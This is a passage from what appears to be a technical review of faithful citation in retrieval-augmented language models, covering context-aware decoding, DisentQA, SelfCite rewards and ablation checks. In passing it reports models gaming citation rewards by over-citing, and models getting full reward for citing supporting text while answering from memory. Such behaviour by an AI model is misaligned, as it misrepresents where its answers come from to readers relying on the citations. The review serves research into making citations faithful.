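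*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives a case where the answer changed. A passage stated that Michael Gambon took over the role of Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model answered "Michael Gambon" with or without the passage, but context-aware decoding made it answer "Richard Harris", the first actor.

Tao and Agrawal's remedy is a gate that copies the prediction made without the text if it nearly agrees with the prediction made with the text and the model is confident without it. When this happens at every word, the result is exactly the closed-book answer. They designed the gate to protect correct answers, but a system that recorded the gate's decisions could also tell the reader when it wrote an answer from the predictions made without the text, and leave out the citation.

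As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out, context-aware decoding doubles the computation, because each word takes two passes through the model. It also needs the model's probabilities for every possible next word, so outsiders can't apply it to a service that returns only text.

### Training on false passages

Developers can also train a model to follow its context, instead of correcting it at every word. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues did this with T5 in *DisentQA* (2022), using search-engine questions and passages that answered them. They added two kinds of training example. In the first, they swapped names in the passage, as Longpre and colleagues had. For example, they replaced Ukraine with Brazil as the country bordering Poland and Belarus, and trained the model to answer "Brazil". In the second, they gave the model an empty or unrelated passage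 and trained it to reply "unanswerable". The table gives the 11-billion-parameter version's accuracy in per cent.

| Training examples | Correct passage | Altered passage | Abstains on unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passages only | 79.3 | 66.8 | – |
| With altered passages | 80.7 | 79.6 | – |
| With empty and unrelated passages | 80.8 | 69.3 | 27.7 |
| With all of these | 78.3 | 85.0 | 99.3 |

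The two kinds of example work much better together, and combining them lowers accuracy on correct passages by only one point. A model that follows 85 per cent of altered passages and abstains on nearly all unrelated ones has clearly learned to depend on its context in these tests. But the tests are easy, because every altered answer is a name, every useful passage comes from the dataset rather than a search engine, and unrelated passages are easy to recognise. Zhang and colleagues found a harder trade-off with passages that lacked only the key fact. More training examples with answers made models answer too often without that fact, and more examples of abstaining made them abstain when they should have answered.

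Neeman and colleagues also trained a version that gives two answers, one labelled as coming from the passage and the other from memory. The "memory" answer did not come from memory alone, because its accuracy varied with the passage. It was right 31.1 per cent of the time with no passage, 44.7 per cent with an altered passage and 74.9 per cent with the correct one. When an altered passage credited psychoanalysis to Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud, the model gave Remak as both answers. The model had learned to write two labelled answers, but the labels may not reflect where the answers came from.

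### Rewarding citations that matter

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train the citations directly, with a reward built from the removal and keep-only tests. For a statement *r*, retrieved context *C* and cited sentences *E*,

reward = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

The reward is high if the statement is likely given only the cited sentences but not given only the rest of the context. For each statement, the model proposes ten citations and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues then trained the model on 2,000 answers to prefer the improved citations to the original ones, so that it no longer needs to propose several for each statement.

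The starting model, with 8 billion parameters, had a citation F1 of 73.8. Picking the best of ten proposals raised this to 77.5, training raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. GPT-4o assigned these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statement. The results therefore show that a reward based on what caused the statement improves support, but nobody measured how much it improves faithfulness.

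The earlier worked example suggests where the reward should help. For the obscure fact, the answer's probability is 0.88 with the path alone and 0.20 without it, so the reward for citing the path is log(0.88 / 0.20) = 1.48. For the well-known fact, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.85, so the reward is only 0.03, and a wrong citation would score only slightly lower. Citing nothing would score log(0.84 / 0.90) = −0.07, so the system would still cite the path for an answer that hardly needed it. An easy improvement would be to show no citation when the reward is below a set minimum.

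The reward handles duplicates better than leave-one-out, because if the model cites both copies of a fact, both are removed together. But a model can raise its reward by citing too much. In one test without a correction for length, training nearly doubled citation length and lowered citation F1.

SelfCite changes the citations rather than the answers. Picking among proposed citations leaves the answer's wording unchanged, and training left accuracy almost the same, at 69.8 against 69.6. This is a sensible way to make a citation point to whatever influenced the answer, but it can't make an answer rest on the text if it didn't before. Picking among proposals takes about ten extra scoring runs per statement, because an average of 4.8 distinct proposals remain and each needs two runs. The trained model needs no extra runs.

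Newer reward schemes have mostly gone back to checking whether the cited text supports the answer. *REFACT* (2026) rewards a model if its cited facts are enough to answer the question, which resembles the keep-only test. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains search agents with a judge model that checks a list of requirements against the cited pages, and adds this reward only when the final answer is correct. Both schemes can give full reward to a model that answers from memory and cites text that supports the answer.

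Khan and Bhuyan found no clear improvement in citations from training that mainly rewards correct answers, and two 2026 studies suggest why. Removing all the faithfulness rewards from *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical question-answering system, raised its fabrication rate from 4.7 to 28.5 per cent, while accuracy went from 75.1 to 74.8. In *RSAT* (2026), which trains small models to cite table cells, the same change cut one model's faithfulness score from 0.977 to 0.117, and its answers got slightly better. Rewarding accuracy alone seems to do almost nothing to make a model's evidence faithful. But if answers are equally accurate whether or not the evidence is faithful, the faithfulness rewards may have improved the evidence without changing how the model arrives at its answers.

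*MedAgent-R1* reports that if developers also train the model to reproduce the retrieved text, it partly memorises the evidence instead of learning to use it. Leaving that text out of the training signal kept fabrication at 4.7 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent when it was included.

### Checking each answer by running the model again

A system can also leave the model unchanged and apply the ablation test to every answer before showing it. This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text.

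Suppose the system retrieved five passages and cited one of them. The simplest check takes a single extra run, but the requirements for a sound test add others:

| Change to the prompt | What it tests | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited passage | Whether the answer depends on it | 1 |
| Remove all five passages | Whether memory alone gives the same answer | 1 |
| Keep only the cited passage | Whether that passage is enough | 1 |
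| Remove one uncited passage | Whether any removal would change the answer | 1 |
| Change nothing | Whether the answer varies by chance | 1 |

This makes five extra runs, or six in all. Testing each of the five passages separately takes five removals, the closed-book run and the unchanged run, or seven extra runs. Testing every combination takes 2⁵ = 32 runs, one of which the system has already done. ContextCite also uses at least 32, so with only five passages its random sampling saves no runs compared with computing exact Shapley values.

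The results justify only some labels. If the answer changes when the cited passage is removed, and stays the same in the two control runs, a developer can fairly label the answer as dependent on that passage. If the answer stays the same without the cited passage but changes when all five passages are removed, either another passage also supplies it or the cited one didn't matter. If it stays the same even in the closed-book run, the accurate label is "the model gives this answer without any sources". Wallat and colleagues' proposed label, "model memory", would go too far, because the model may have taken the answer from the passage even though it could also have recalled it.

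Withholding every unchanged answer would be worse, because it would remove "Berlin" and most other well-known facts, which are the answers most likely to be right. Judging by Abbas and colleagues' experiment, it would also remove many answers that did come from the text.

Some answers will get the wrong label. On a yes-or-no question, a model guessing without the passage will often repeat its first answer by luck. A strict prompt would also cause errors because, as Canedo found, it suppresses much of the model's own knowledge. The closed-book run should therefore let the model use that knowledge.

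Even so, this is the only one of the four strategies that tests the causal condition for the specific answer the reader sees. If an answer passes and its citation also supports it, it meets Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation, about as far as anyone can check from outside the model. The test requires several times the computation and is inconclusive for many of the easiest questions.

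### Obeying the text means repeating its mistakes

Restricted writing, context-aware decoding and training on false passages all push a model towards whatever it retrieves, and the retrieved text is sometimes wrong. Jiang and colleagues measured both sides of this with a single dial, τ:

new probability ∝ p(without text)^(1−τ) × p(with text)^τ

At τ = 0 the model answers from memory, at τ = 1 it reads the text in the ordinary way, and τ = 2 is context-aware decoding with α = 1. Each model was first tested on what it already knew, then given correct text where its memory was wrong and false text where its memory was right. The table gives the share of correct answers for Llama 3 8B.

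| Setting | Text right, memory wrong | Text wrong, memory right |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only (τ = 0) | 2% | 92% |
| Mostly text (τ = 0.75) | 71% | 18% |
| Ordinary reading (τ = 1) | 59.5% | 4.5% |
| Context-aware decoding (τ = 2) | 21.8% | 0.8% |
| Adaptive setting | 75.0% | 33.3% |

No fixed setting does well in both columns. With ordinary reading, the models already followed nearly all the false text, so context-aware decoding could increase this only slightly. For example, all four models answered "Lyon" when a passage named it as the capital of France.

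The adaptive setting, Jiang and colleagues' own method, gives more weight at each word to whichever source makes the model more confident. It improved this model's results in both columns, but the model still gave the wrong answer in two thirds of the conflicts where memory was right. On ordinary questions with correct passages, it lowered one Qwen model's accuracy from 60.4 to 48.4 per cent. Confidence is a weak guide to which source is right, since a well-written false passage can make a model very confident.

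How closely a model should follow retrieved text depends on whether the text or the model's memory is wrong more often. If a company's own documents are right in 90 of every 100 conflicts with a model's memory, a model that always follows the documents gets 90 of those answers right, and one that always answers from memory gets at most ten. Errors from the documents are also easier to fix than errors from memory, because someone can find the bad passage and correct it. Always following retrieved text is much harder to defend on the open web, where anyone can plant a false page.

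A system can leave some conflicts between the retrieved text and the model's memory for the reader to settle. It can run the model once with the text and once without, and show both answers when they differ, so that the reader doesn't have to rely on the model to mention the conflict. Neeman and colleagues tried to train a model to give this pair of answers in a single output. Separate runs require one extra call, but the passage can't affect the answer from memory because it isn't in the prompt for that run.
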